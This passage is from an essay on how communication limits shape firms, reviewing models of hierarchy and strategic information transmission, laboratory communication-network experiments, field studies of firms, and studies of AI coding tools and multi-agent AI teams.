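Farach's formula for layers of management gives five layers for a firm with 200,000 workers and a span of 20. With this floor, the firm could never have fewer than three layers, whereas without one it could eventually manage with a single layer. Small changes in span can matter a good deal in a tall hierarchy. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a firm in which a person or an AI can fill each position, and it multiplies the spans at successive levels to get the firm's size. Doubling the span at the top therefore doubles the number of positions at every level below it.

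The floor stands for consequential decisions that nobody can easily try out first. Farach's example is a newsroom, where AI tools can write the routine items but publishing a disputed story remains the editor's decision. He says he assumes the floors and hasn't measured them, so we can't use the model to determine whether real firms have one. If AI made it easy to try several options in parallel, some of these decisions would become ordinary computation and the floor would fall.

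The limit also applies to one manager. Patel's firm would make more copies of the manager, and Farach allows that a firm could add managers at a cost his model leaves out. But the copies would make separate decisions that someone would have to combine or reconcile, which brings back the delay in Radner's model.

### When people have reasons to shade the truth

In the models discussed so far, everyone reports honestly. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, notes that Radner's model and Bolton and Dewatripont's leave out incentives. The AI models of Ide and Talamàs and of Farach have no misreporting either. But people in firms often want different things, and they may shape what they say to get them.

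In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* introduced the standard model of communication between people whose interests differ. One person has information and another makes the decision. Talking is free, but nobody can verify what is said. Suppose the best budget for a division is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 million dollars. Headquarters wants to give the division the best amount. The division's manager knows that amount but always wants 1 million more. If headquarters believed exact figures, a manager who needed 4 million would ask for 5. Headquarters knows this, so it can't take exact figures at face value.

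The manager can still convey some information. Suppose she says only whether the best budget is below or above 3 million. Headquarters then gives the average for that range, which is 1.5 million or 6.5 million. A manager who needs exactly 3 million would like 4 million, which is halfway between the two, so she is indifferent. She prefers the smaller budget if she needs less than 3 million and the larger one if she needs more, so she has nothing to gain from lying. Three or more ranges won't work with a disagreement this large, because a manager near one of the boundaries would always want to exaggerate.

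The manager's message therefore carries at most 0.88 bits, the entropy of a choice with probabilities of 30% and 70%. More bandwidth would not raise that limit. If she wanted only $100,000 too much, her message could distinguish up to seven ranges, and if she wanted $2.5 million or more too much, headquarters would learn nothing from her. In this model, how much information gets through depends entirely on how closely the interests of the manager and headquarters agree.

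Alonso and colleagues used this kind of communication to study who should make decisions in a firm with two divisions. Each division does better when its decisions suit local conditions, which only its own manager knows, but the firm also benefits if the divisions do similar things. For example, a multinational can save money by selling one design everywhere, but it loses customers whose tastes differ. The managers care too much about their own divisions. They can either report to headquarters, which decides for both, or talk to each other and each decide for their own division.

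Alonso and colleagues found that if two divisions are alike and their managers' interests are close enough, letting the managers decide separately is always better than having headquarters decide, even when coordination is extremely important. Managers do tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters cares about both divisions. But as coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions and imposes a compromise. Each manager expects this and exaggerates more, so headquarters learns less. When managers decide for themselves, communication improves as coordination becomes more important, because a failure to coordinate would hurt them both and they become more willing to listen to each other. General Motors did something similar in 1923, when Alfred Sloan set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange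 information while the divisions kept their authority.

These results don't depend on any physical limit on communication, so making it faster or cheaper wouldn't change them. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, review other work in which giving up control is the better response to distorted reports. Wouter Dessein (2002) showed that a boss may do best by letting a better-informed subordinate decide, if their interests are close enough. Keeping a veto makes things worse, because the subordinate again distorts information to avoid it. Preston McAfee and John McMillan (1995) found that losses grow with the number of layers information passes through, because the firm has to reward people at each layer for sharing what they know. In their model, this puts firms with very many layers at a disadvantage against smaller ones.

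One result favours Patel's centralized firm. Mookherjee explains that if communication and information processing are free, and some further conditions hold, no delegated arrangement can beat a central authority, because the centre can ask everyone for their information and issue the instructions that the delegated firm would have arrived at. The further conditions are demanding. The centre must be able to write contracts of any complexity and commit to them in advance, and its subordinates must not collude. Alonso and colleagues drop the assumption of commitment, so headquarters does whatever looks best after hearing its managers' reports, and the managers know this.

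Patel avoids this problem by assuming that the copies have no interests at odds with the firm's. If that is right, they have no reason to distort their reports, which would be an advantage over human firms even if the copies communicated only by memo. If it is wrong, more bandwidth would not make their reports true, but it could help by letting them send evidence instead of claims. The division manager could send headquarters her complete order book instead of a budget request, and an AI could perhaps send the internal state behind its answer. Headquarters would then need time to go through the order book and a way to check that nothing was missing.

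## Laboratory experiments that vary who can talk to whom

The managers in Radner's model follow the fastest procedure from the first step, but real people have to work out a procedure and may settle on a poor one. Since the late 1940s, researchers have studied this by bringing strangers into a laboratory, deciding who can send messages to whom, and giving every group the same problem. Because the researcher assigns the channels, the results can't be explained by better groups having built better channels.

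### Five people and a common symbol

Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, divided 100 MIT undergraduates into groups of five. The experiment is better known from the article he published in 1951. Each student had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the only symbol that appeared on all five cards. Each problem ended when all five students had switched on a light to indicate their answer. They sat around a table with partitions between them and could communicate only by passing written notes through slots.

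Leavitt created four networks by blocking some of the slots. In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link cut. In the wheel, four people could each write only to a fifth in the centre. In the Y, one person was linked to three others, one of whom was also linked to the fifth. Five groups worked in each network, and each group solved 15 problems.

Any of these networks needs at least eight messages, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer, but in theory the circle should be faster than the wheel. If each person can send one note per step, the number of people who know what is on a given card can at most double with each step, so reaching all five takes at least three steps. A circle can finish in three. A wheel needs five, one for the others to send their information to the person in the centre and four for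 that person to send the answer to each of them.

These are the averages for the groups in each network:

| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fastest correct solution, in seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of one's own job, 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

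The wheel groups were faster, at least in their best times. Leavitt warned that times varied so much between groups that he hadn't really tested for differences in typical speed.

A circle has one more link than a chain, so a circle group could have left one link unused and worked exactly as a chain does. Instead, the circle groups used every link on every problem, sent far more messages than the chain groups and were hardly any faster. They never settled on a consistent procedure, whereas the wheel groups usually had one by the fourth or fifth problem. Of the 25 people in the circle groups, 17 said their group needed to plan or organize, but the five groups sent only 15 messages about organization in total, compared with 42 to 45 in each of the other networks.

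Centralization also had disadvantages. People at the edge of the wheel liked their jobs least, and everyone depended on the person in the centre. In one wheel group that person mistook the notes he received for answers and passed them on, which delayed the group for several problems. The circle groups made more errors but corrected 61% of them, a larger share than in any other network.

Many of the students also found a better code. Since there were only six symbols, they could write down the one missing from their card instead of the five on it. Either message picks out one of six possible cards and so carries log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, but the shorter one takes much less time to write. (In at least one wheel group, a member who suggested this was told not to do it.)

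Leavitt's results combine a network's effect on a group's work with its effect on the group's ability to organize itself. Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon (1955) tried to separate the two in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*. They compared wheels and circles with fully connected groups, and gave members time between problems to write to each other about organization. They concluded that restricting who could talk to whom slowed groups down mainly by making it harder to agree on who should do what. Fully connected groups that settled on a hierarchy were about as fast as the wheels.

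More time does not always help a group organize. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. In fully connected groups, everyone mostly sent messages to everyone else, while groups with a central member worked through that person. When each member could reach several others but not the whole group, the groups appeared to stay completely disorganized.

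The early experiments are a poor guide to modern offices. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) point out in *Facts and Figuring* that people could use only one link at a time, so additional links made it harder to know who had been told what. In a meeting or group chat, one message reaches everybody, and everybody knows that it has.

### When good answers spread too fast

Leavitt's problem was easy in one respect, because anyone who knew what was on all five cards could be sure of the answer. Someone designing a product or choosing a strategy usually can't tell whether a better option exists, so a group doing such work has to decide how long to keep looking.

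David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007, using problem solvers that could copy a neighbour's solution or look for a new one. As Shore and colleagues summarize the results, members of well-connected networks quickly converged on a fairly good solution, while those in less connected networks were slower but eventually found better ones.

Suppose ten people each start with a different product design, and the best design scores 60 out of 100. If everyone can see it, all ten may switch to it and improve it through small changes until it reaches 70, where any further small change makes it worse. One of the abandoned designs scored only 40 but could have been improved step by step to 100. With slower communication, someone might still have been working on that design when it passed 70. Researchers call such a problem rugged because a map of the scores would have many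 separate peaks.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) tested the idea on people and got the opposite result. *Collaborative learning in networks* reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional landscape for its highest payoff. Groups in networks that spread information quickly did better than groups in slower networks, even though the landscape was meant to favour slow ones.

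A later experiment with skilled participants supported the simulation. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 data scientists to build statistical models that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales. They had to choose which of 14 variables to include, which gives 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem for 15 rounds from the same starting solutions. One group was fully connected, and the other was arranged in a ring, with each person linked only to the four nearest members. The fully connected group saw only its current top four solutions, so people in both groups had four solutions to read.

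After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the less connected groups. By the end, the less connected groups had found the better solution in all eight trials, and their best solutions were on average 20% better. They found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did. If the network made no difference, one kind of group would win all eight trials only 0.8% of the time. Both kinds of group tried new solutions equally often, but members of the less connected groups did so from more varied starting points.

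The design favours this outcome. When a participant tried a solution that turned out worse, the software returned her to her previous one, so she could not work through worse solutions to reach a better one except by copying someone. Brackbill and Centola chose this rule to represent workplaces that expect continual improvement, and they say that relaxing the assumptions of the original simulation has produced conflicting results.

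Shore and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts's results and Lazer and Friedman's are less contradictory than they look. They argue that clustering, in which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, suppresses search in both. People in a cluster see several neighbours agree on a solution and take that as a reason to adopt it. The data-science experiment can't separate the effect of clustering from that of short paths, because its fully connected groups had both the most clustering and the shortest paths.

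Other researchers attribute the difference to how people use what they see. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, a 2016 summary of research on group decisions from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that well-connected networks are better when members adopt the most common solution, and less connected ones are better when members copy the best performer. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) built a model in which people can also combine their different perspectives to find solutions that neither would reach alone. In the model, groups that only copy often do worse than the same people working independently, while highly connected networks do best when members mainly collaborate. This result is theoretical, but I find it plausible that it captures something the experiments miss, because most of them let participants see each other's answers but not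 discuss them.

### Taking breaks from each other

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied when people were in contact instead of whom they were connected to. They put people in groups of three and gave each person 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Members saw the others' previous routes every round in one condition, every third round in another, and never in the last.

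A person was close to the solution if 22 or 23 of the 25 legs of her route were right and nobody in her group had yet found the shortest route. The table also gives how often people who were close then improved their route:

| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Rounds spent close to the solution | Improved when close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
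| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 18.5% | 2.9% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 8.0% | 7.1% |

People in constant contact got close much more often, but once there they mostly stopped improving. They were close and then improved in 0.5% of rounds (the product of the last two columns), compared with 0.9% for people in intermittent contact and 0.6% for people with none. The average route was equally good with constant and intermittent contact, and worse with no contact. So intermittent contact gave groups average routes as good as those from constant contact, while keeping isolation's advantage in finding the best solutions. It did not clearly beat isolation at finding the shortest route, because a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance.

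Copying better routes alone can't explain the benefit, because the person with the best route in the group also improved most in rounds with contact. The others' routes were worse overall but contained some correct legs that hers lacked, and there were more such legs to borrow after two rounds apart.

In further trials, people could reload their own best route with one click. They tried 20 to 29% fewer different routes, and groups in all three conditions found the shortest route in 38 to 39% of trials. Always having a good answer at hand discouraged search, whether the answer came from a colleague or from the person's own earlier attempts.

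The review *Collective minds* describes a similar result from Derex and Boyd for inventions that build on each other. Groups of six tried to discover three successive levels of virtual chemical compounds. Groups that worked as three pairs and exchanged members twice got further than groups in which all six worked together throughout.

Patel's central AI would constantly reabsorb what its copies learn, which is closest to the constant-contact condition. If AI workers behave like the people in these experiments, the firm would do better to let copies work apart for a while before merging their results. This is a stronger objection to constant sharing than to wide channels, because a firm can leave a channel unused. But someone has to know when to do that, and Leavitt's circle groups could have ignored a link but didn't.

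### Sharing facts and sharing conclusions

Whether more contact helps may also depend on what people share. Shore and colleagues asked networks of 16 people to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target would be, and where and when it would happen. Participants had 25 minutes, during which they could search for a new clue once a minute, pass clues to their neighbours, and look at their neighbours' current answers. Each participant earned money for every minute she had a correct answer registered.

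One network had four tightly linked clusters of four people, with a few links between clusters. Another replaced some of those links with shortcuts, which let messages cross the network in fewer steps but made the clusters looser. A third was a hierarchy of clusters, and the last was a simple ring. Shore and colleagues ran 51 sessions in all.

People in the four-cluster network wasted fewer searches on clues others had already found, because they knew what their neighbours had and looked for something different. But they also proposed fewer theories, about 35 per session compared with 41 in the ring and the network with shortcuts, after adjusting for experience and problem set. People in clustered positions copied their neighbours' answers more, and the answers they copied were more likely to be wrong.

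On this task, the advantage in finding facts outweighed the narrower range of theories. The four-cluster network earned about $3.92 a minute in total in its first session on the reference problem, 66 cents more than the ring and 36 cents more than the network with shortcuts. Shore and colleagues caution that the narrower range of theories could matter more on other problems. They suggest that people share their raw information widely but keep their working theories to themselves while they are still gathering facts. This is difficult in practice because people's theories partly determine which facts they look for.

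Isolation is a clear disadvantage in tasks that also require people to agree. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Coordination under local and noisy information*, gave members of a group a common goal but only partial and unreliable information, which they could share with their neighbours. Groups agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local connections, especially when the information was unevenly spread, and small pockets of people held on to the wrong answer.

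### Changing the channel itself

These experiments all changed who was in contact or when, but a few others have varied the medium. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis and colleagues gave pairs of people practical problems, such as assembling equipment when one person had the parts and the other had the instructions. Pairs who could talk took roughly half as long as pairs who had to write or type. Adding video to the voice channel made little further difference, although video carries far more data than speech. So a wider channel helped when it let people express themselves faster, but not much when it only added data they didn't need.

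BrainNet, an experiment that Rajesh Rao, Andrea Stocco and colleagues published in 2019, directly connected the brains of three people playing a simplified Tetris. The only decision was whether to rotate a falling block. Two players could see where the block had to fit. Each chose yes or no by looking at one of two flickering lights, and scalp electrodes detected which one. The third player couldn't see the target. For a yes answer, a magnetic pulse to the back of her head made her see a flash of light. She then made her own choice using the same method. Five groups of three got the right result 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

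This shows that a message can go from one brain to another without speech or hand movements. But each sender's answer carried at most one bit and took several seconds to send, and saying "rotate" would have been quicker and more reliable. The receiver also had to interpret the flash by a rule she had learned beforehand, as she would a word. BrainNet transferred nothing like a thought or a memory, so we can't infer from it how a group would perform if its members could share those.

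### From small groups to firms

Teams can perform better as they grow, even though their members work less hard. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, teams of up to 32 people mapped reports from a crisis. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone and did more of the easy subtasks, but they collaborated more as teams grew. The largest teams outperformed the same number of people working alone.

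A group of thirty-two people is still far smaller than an organization of 200,000. Nobody in these experiments receives a thousand reports a week, and Brackbill and Centola deliberately limited what each person had to read. The limit on how much people can absorb, which dominates in a large firm, therefore hardly appears, and the experiments can't show how much a firm would gain if its managers could take in more.

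Most of the experiments also leave out the conflicts of interest that limit communication in Crawford and Sobel's model. A participant who is paid for her own correct answers gains nothing by misleading a colleague, and sharing a clue takes her almost no effort. In Shore and colleagues' experiment, people sharing information used an average of 93% of the links available to them. The participants were also strangers using pseudonyms, with no reason to trust one person more than another. Shore and colleagues say they can't know how trust and common experience would change their results.

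The time scale is just as different. Leavitt's groups worked for about 50 minutes, and Bernstein and colleagues' participants spent at most 14 minutes on a map. A firm has years to develop the procedures that the circle groups lacked. Some of its projects also run for months before anyone can tell whether they were worth starting. An experiment in which people spend two rounds apart cannot show whether a product team should work alone for a week or a year.

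## What happened in firms when communication became faster or cheaper

Firms choose how their people communicate, so a well-managed firm may have both better channels and better results without one causing the other. Researchers therefore look for cases where something outside the firm changed the channels, or persuade a firm to run an experiment. Unlike the strangers in the laboratory, the people in these studies work together for months or years and sometimes compete for promotion.

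### The telegraph and the railway

The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *The Visible Hand* (1977), traces the modern management hierarchy to American railways. In October 1841 two trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on. Samuel Morse did not open his first telegraph line until 1844, so news on the railway travelled no faster than the trains, and local staff had to know what they were allowed to decide. The company responded to the collision by splitting the railway into divisions, giving each a manager responsible for its trains, and defining who reported to whom.

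The New York and Erie Railroad, which was several hundred miles long, began dispatching trains by telegraph in 1851. Daniel McCallum, who became its general superintendent a few years later, had his staff telegraph hourly reports of where each train was and why any train was late. Clerks entered the reports in tables showing the position of every train on the line. McCallum still kept the railroad split into divisions. He thought one superintendent could personally look after fifty miles of railway but not five hundred, and that long railways did badly because they lacked a proper system.

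The telegraph had low bandwidth, even by human standards, but its advantage was low latency. A Morse operator sent perhaps 25 words a minute, or about 2 bits per second by the calculation used earlier for the typist. A mailbag on a train carried far more words per hour, but a telegraph message could arrive before the train did. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in *The Magnetic Telegraph, Price and Quantity Data, and the New Management of Capital* (1992) that the telegraph saved American railways a great deal of capital, because telegraphic dispatching let them run trains in both directions on a single track instead of building a second one.

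That seems to have been a large gain, but the Erie has no comparison group. Its traffic, rules and management were all changing in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the telegraph.

### Headquarters and distant plants

In *Proximity and Investment* (2013), Giroud studied how US manufacturing plants changed when new airline routes shortened the trip from headquarters. For example, managers at a Boston company with a plant in Memphis had to fly through Atlanta until October 1986, when Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and started flying there directly from Boston. Between 1977 and 2005, 10,533 plants got a faster connection. Giroud compared the change at each of them with the change over the same years at thousands of plants that had no new route yet.

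Investment at the newly connected plants rose by 8 to 9%, or $213,000 to $239,000 in 1997 dollars. Their productivity (output relative to all inputs) rose by 1.3 to 1.4%, which was worth $67,000 to $93,000 in profit. Only routes that saved at least two hours on the round trip had a significant effect.

An airline might open a route to Memphis because Memphis is booming, and the boom, rather than the route, might explain the rise in investment at plants there. Giroud controlled for this by comparing plants in the same area whose headquarters were in different places. He also found no change before a route opened. Investment rose six to twelve months after the opening, and productivity rose after twelve to eighteen months. These delays are roughly what one would expect if managers had to visit, learn something and act on it.

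All these firms already had telephones, so the estimates measure the added value of easier visits. The effect was larger in the earlier years, before the internet and video conferencing were widely available, which suggests that those technologies partly replace visits. It was also larger where managers at headquarters were short of time. But plant managers may also work harder if the boss can easily drop in, and Giroud's estimates don't separate this effect from that of what the boss learns.

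Easier communication can also change who makes decisions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, give the example of ambassadors, who could once decide on war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Now that communication is easier, they make few major decisions. Nurses, by contrast, have gained responsibility because information technology lets them diagnose complaints that used to need a doctor.

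In Garicano's model, decisions move up the hierarchy when it becomes easier to ask a superior, and down when it becomes easier for workers to acquire knowledge themselves. Bloom and colleagues looked for both effects in American and European manufacturing firms. They asked who decided on investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and who set the pace of work on the factory floor. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that brings a company's data on orders, stocks, staff and finance into one system. Production workers had more autonomy where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. Information technology was also associated with wider spans of control. In firms with an intranet, an internal network that makes communication easier, both plant managers and workers had less autonomy.

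Firms that want to centralize might be more likely to install an intranet. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used differences in telecommunications regulation, which makes intranets more expensive in some countries than in others. For planning software, they used a plant's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier is based, because the software spread outward from there. The results became stronger when they used these measures.

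This supports part of Patel's account, since cheaper communication does seem to centralize decisions. But the study measures who decides, and a firm can centralize without performing any better. AI also makes knowledge easier to acquire, which decentralizes decisions, so we can't tell from this finding which effect would be stronger in an AI firm.

### Two colleagues in one room

The police force in Greater Manchester accidentally ran something close to an experiment on conversation. A call handler answers an emergency call and types a description of the incident into a log. A radio operator reads the log and sends an officer. Between November 2009 and January 2012, handlers and operators worked in four buildings across the city, and the phone system gave each call to the next free handler across all four. About one time in four, the handler was in the same room as the operator responsible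 for the neighbourhood where the incident occurred.

Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2020), in *Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations*, compared the two situations across nearly a million incidents. When the two colleagues were in the same room, officers reached the scene about 2% sooner, which is about 24 seconds of the median 20-minute response. The handler took 2.5% longer to become available for the next call, which is less than 2 seconds of the average 1.15 minutes spent unavailable after a call. These averages include many incidents in which the two colleagues presumably never spoke.

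The gain was larger for urgent work. In 2012 the force moved all the handlers to one building and the operators to two others. The separation made responses 8% slower, or about a minute at the median, for incidents that handlers had classified as violent crimes. Pairs who had been faster when they shared a room lost that advantage once separated, so it came from sharing a room and not from the pairs themselves.

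Operators in other buildings already had the full log and could send the handler electronic messages. The log was sometimes unclear and sometimes too detailed. Handlers wrote down many details that an operator didn't need, and operators often found it quicker to ask for the important points than to look for them in the text. A conversation like this helps by sending fewer bits. The handler has just spoken to the caller and knows what matters, so he or she can select the important points and leave the operator less to absorb.

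Battiston and colleagues couldn't tell whether the benefit came from speaking, from quick questions and answers or from the workers seeing each other, and they say a telephone might have worked as well. Within the room, the gain was greater when the two desks were close together. Being in the same building was not enough to produce the gain, according to the London School of Economics, with which all three researchers were affiliated.

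Handlers' career incentives also affected how much they helped operators. Supervisors judged handlers partly on how quickly they became available for new calls, so time spent helping an operator counted against them. Handlers helped more just after moving to a higher pay grade, when they had less need to impress their supervisors, and less in the month of their performance review, even with the same colleague in the same room. Part of the limit was therefore a conflict of interest like those in models of strategic communication, although the handlers in Manchester only had to withhold information, not distort it.

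### Conversations that nobody started

At an American call centre that sold television, phone and internet packages, the best agents knew things the others didn't, such as which products to bundle and what to suggest when a customer failed a credit check. The system assigned calls at random, yet an agent at the 75th percentile earned about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. The agents knew who the best sellers were and believed their advice would help. Many worked in the same office as the best sellers and could have asked them in person.

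Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, randomly paired 653 of these agents for four weeks in 2017. Some pairs got a worksheet with instructions for each agent to describe a difficult call, ask the partner for advice and write it down. If they filled it in, the company encouraged them to talk again over a free lunch. Other pairs got a bonus for raising their joint sales, some got both, and a control group got neither. The structured meetings raised average sales by more than 15%, and the gain lasted at least twenty weeks after the experiment ended.

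In an earlier working paper, Sandvik and colleagues estimated a gain of 24% from the meetings and 13% from the bonus alone during the four weeks, after which the bonus group's gain disappeared. Adding the bonus to the meetings made little difference. Weak sellers paired with strong ones improved the most, and their partners did no worse than before. Most of the worksheets contained specific sales advice, and agents who had written some down had the largest lasting gains.

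So the agents with the knowledge were willing to share it, but the others hadn't asked. One agent described an "intimidation factor" and said the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the company's best sellers. In Tulane University's *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?* (2020), Jason Sandvik says open offices and communal spaces aren't always enough, and managers have to intervene deliberately.

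The experiment did not change the bandwidth of any channel. A few conversations a week carry very little information compared with a computer network, yet they produced a larger gain than the direct flights or the shared room. AI workers would presumably not be too embarrassed to ask, and they might not need to, since a firm could give every copy the best seller's technique from the start.

Microsoft sent its staff home in March 2020, which stopped chance meetings but left their communication tools working. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2022) followed 61,182 of its US employees through the first half of 2020. It used those who had already been working remotely as the comparison group, because the pandemic didn't change where they worked. The move to remote work cut by about a quarter the share of collaboration time that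 people spent with contacts outside their own part of the company's network. People also communicated less in real time and more through messages that could be answered later.

Yang and colleagues think this may make it harder for people to get new information from other parts of the company. They didn't measure whether the company's work got worse, and the laboratory results on search give some reason to think looser contact between groups can help. The study shows that people with good video, chat and email can still end up talking to a narrower circle of colleagues.

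### Code that waits for readers

AI coding tools let people produce work much faster but don't make their colleagues read any faster, so the place where work piles up should show where the next limit is.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before it joins the shared version. The company did not limit how much AI its developers used.

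At one company, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute an increase by a factor of about 1.5 to AI tools, after comparing each developer before and after adoption and removing the company-wide trend. Other methods give smaller and less certain estimates, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

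The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

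Pull requests that the company labelled AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and merging than others of similar size by the same author. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues interpret the delay as work piling up for people with fixed capacity. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though this measure would not detect slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

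Code review is partly communication, because the reviewer has to work out what the author did and why. The code arrives instantly, but people absorb it slowly. The reviewer also has to judge whether the change is correct and whether the company wants it. An AI reviewer that received the author's complete internal state might understand the change at once, but it would be more likely to share the author's mistakes, and catching those is much of the reason for having a second reader.

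Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far the extra code gets. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised:

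| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity measured in commits was up by 180%, but releases were up by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A one-stage example shows how strict this is. If code X and human effort H count equally and both start at 1, output is

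Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. With unlimited code, output rises by only 26%.

The formula lumps together everything people do after the code exists, so it doesn't distinguish between reading, testing, deciding and waiting for a meeting. The table helps a little by showing where the multiple falls. The steepest drop, from 17.3 to 3.9, is between lines of code and files changed, which both measure the developer's own work before any colleague has to read it. Part of that drop may simply reflect long-winded AI code. Review comes between the pull request and the release, where the multiple falls by about half. Even there, a team that releases monthly may keep that schedule while putting more into each release, so counting releases would understate the gain.

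Demirer and colleagues checked four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people take time to discover and adopt new ones, and the data don't show which. Better communication inside the firms would do little to speed up discovery and adoption. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, for which demand may be quite different.

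Review was therefore the visible limit at the company He and colleagues studied, and demand or quality appears to be the limit in the app stores. Neither study shows that too little communication bandwidth held developers up.

### How much of the limit is bandwidth

There is good field evidence that easier communication improves performance, but only weak evidence that bandwidth is the main limit. Adding a better channel to the ones people already had raised a plant's productivity by around 1% and cut police response times by 2 to 8%. These percentages measure different things and can't be ranked exactly, but the call centre's larger gain, of more than 15%, came from getting people to use a channel they had always had. In Manchester, career incentives changed how much people told colleagues who worked the same few metres away.

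Small effects from small changes in communication can't rule out a large effect from the enormous change that Patel imagines. Firms have spent decades using divisions, job descriptions and standard procedures to reduce how much communication their work needs, so loosening the limit slightly should bring only a small gain, even if the limit has shaped the whole firm. The Memphis plant with a direct flight to Boston, for example, was still run as a branch plant. The larger gains may only come when a firm reorganizes, as railways did when the telegraph let them share one track. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest that firms do reorganize when communication gets cheaper.

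They don't support it either, and the coding studies are some evidence against it. The change in those studies was large, at least for one stage of the work, but the backlog moved to the people who had to read and judge the results, and perhaps beyond them to customers. On this evidence, bandwidth in the strict sense is one limit among several and rarely the first that a firm reaches. Absorption seems much more likely to be the main one, and a firm of AI workers would probably gain more from having workers who read quickly and have no careers to protect than from more bandwidth between them.

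## How teams of AI agents perform when they communicate in text

Copies of one AI model start with identical weights, but new information that one copy receives stays in its own context until it sends it to the others. In nearly all current systems, it sends that information as text.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and choosing each step based on the result of the last. If slow reading and office politics were all that held human organizations back, teams of agents should already do far better than agents working alone, because they have neither problem.

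### The same budget, alone or in a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team, which gave 260 combinations. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers. In a centralized team, an orchestrator agent hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them. The members of a decentralized team all debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets members exchange some messages directly. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, and its members had to share it.

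The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with each of two team types. On financial analysis, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
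| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Across all the teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. Decentralized teams did somewhat better than centralized ones on web searches (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%), but they did much worse than a single agent at planning (−41.5%).

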